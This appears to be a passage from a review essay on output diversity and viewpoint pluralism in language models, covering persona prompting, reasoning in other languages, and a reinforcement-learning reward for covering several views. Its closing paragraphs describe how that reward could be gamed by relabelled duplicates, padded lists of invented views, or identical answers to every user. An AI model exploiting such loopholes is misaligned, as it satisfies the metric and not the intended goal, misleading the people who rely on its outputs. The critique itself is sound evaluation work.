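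The table's first column counts the different combinations of labels among all 990 ideas. The second gives the average number of categories covered by the first ideas of ten people or sessions, where the minimum is 3. The third gives the average number of new categories that each further idea added to a list.

| Source | Combinations | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
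| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o's lists broadened as quickly as people's, but its lists all started with similar ideas. Giving the model ordinary personas made the first ideas more varied and raised the number of combinations to the human level. It also made each list narrower, probably because the persona kept influencing every idea.

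Deng and colleagues used step-by-step prompting to counter this narrowing. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expanded them into full ideas. In samples of 83, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152 without personas. With ordinary personas, the number reached 240, compared with 196 for people. A similar procedure didn't help people, who produced 184 combinations with it.

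Part of the model's gain may come from having all ten ideas in context together, since the original sessions produced them one at a time. Step-by-step prompting still helped when Deng and colleagues applied it to one idea at a time, but it added less to the effect of personas.

Newer models may need such prompting more. The first ideas from ten sessions with gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.2 categories, about half as many as GPT-4o's and not far above the minimum of 3.

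Rewording an idea is less likely to change these labels than its embedding, but the labels still depend partly on how the idea is presented. A jump rope that counts skips could fall under "progress" if the description mentions records and under "social" if it mentions friends, so the same product would count as two combinations. The study also does not establish how diversity relates to usefulness and feasibility, so some of the 240 combinations may be poor products.

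### Viewpoints and the language of reasoning

A model with a narrower range of viewpoints can give every user the same side of a disputed question. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the Think model lost the most diversity on tasks involving values, with drops of 78% on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figure is weak evidence of lost viewpoints, because that benchmark covers common misconceptions, which a better model should stop repeating.

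*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* tries to widen the range of a model's outputs without further training. A reasoning model normally works through a question in English before it answers. The researchers started this reasoning with a short phrase in another language, such as Hebrew or Norwegian, so that the model continued in that language. They then started the answer with an English phrase to keep the answer in English.

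On NoveltyBench, fifteen answers from Qwen3-8B formed an average of 4.3 groups by meaning when the model always reasoned in English. The average was 5.4 when it always reasoned in one other language, across the fourteen languages tested, and 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language for each answer. Quality ratings for the single non-English languages were only about one point lower than for English on a 100-point scale. Languages whose internal representations were further from those for English tended to produce more groups.

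The researchers then tested cultural pluralism with 282 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They asked the model each question fifteen times and measured pluralism as the entropy of its answers divided by the maximum possible entropy.

The table shows this score multiplied by 100. In the column for translated questions, the question itself appeared in fifteen languages.

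| Model | English reasoning | Higher temperature | Request for novelty | Translated questions | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

Mixed reasoning scored highest on three of the four models. On Qwen3-32B, asking for a novel answer worked better.

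A model can't raise this score by paraphrasing, because it has to choose a different option, but it could raise it by choosing at random. With four options and fifteen responses, random choices would score about 93, well above any result in the table. A higher score could therefore reflect either a wider range of values or less consistent reasoning in languages the model handles less well. The score also doesn't account for how far apart the options are, so moving from "very important" to "rather important" counts as much as moving to "not at all important". The paper acknowledges that entropy is only a proxy for cultural pluralism.

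A second test used 402 questions about everyday life from the BLEnD dataset, where each answer is linked to one or more countries. Mixed reasoning scored highest on all four models, 4 to 9 points above English reasoning. The score here is the entropy over countries, so it can also be high when the answers don't vary. If eight of sixteen countries share an answer, a model that always gives that answer scores $\log 8 / \log 16$, or 75 out of 100.

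A stronger test would compare the responses with the views of real groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two requirements. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people actually hold. Views can differ between groups, so a study has to specify whose views it uses as the reference.

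### Rewarding viewpoints directly

Few training methods reward differing viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) presents a method that trains a model to include several views in a single response, all from within the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. The researchers describe their method as the first to use reinforcement learning from human feedback for this purpose.

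For each situation, the training data contain at least five reference views. The reward adds three parts:

$$R = \alpha_{\text{cov}}\, r_{\text{cov}} + \alpha_{\text{uniq}}\, r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The first part is coverage, the share of reference views that the response matches. Fu and colleagues detect matches with an embedding model fine-tuned for this task. They pair views one to one, so that one vague sentence can't match several references. They also mask frequent words from the question, because shared wording made different views look alike. The second part is the share of the response's views that aren't near-duplicates of each other, and the third rewards a fixed format.

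Training improved how well Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's responses covered the reference views, as judged by a separate classifier. The average score was 27.2 before training, when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without such a request. Some of this gain may come from learning the dataset's style, since the training and test references have the same source. A model wrote the original versions of these references and people reviewed them, though Fu and colleagues call them human perspectives. Results on a separate benchmark, OP-Bench, offer some evidence that the gains extend beyond this dataset.

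The format reward gives up to 0.05 for stating a stance, depending on how many lines follow the template "In the perspective of", a name and an explanation. A model could earn this by writing "In the perspective of freedom" and "In the perspective of autonomy" before two versions of the same argument. Near-duplicates lower the uniqueness part of the reward and can trigger a penalty, but only if the embedding model detects the similarity despite the different names.

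The reward also lacks a term for validity. Suppose there are six reference views, and a response lists five distinct views, three of which match. Coverage is 3/6 and uniqueness is 5/5. If the model adds five more distinct views that nobody holds, both values stay the same, while validity falls from 3/5 to 3/10. Extra views can raise coverage but never lower it, so the reward encourages longer lists.

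Because the reward scores each response separately, it doesn't encourage differences between responses. A model could give every user the same six views in the same order and still receive the maximum score.
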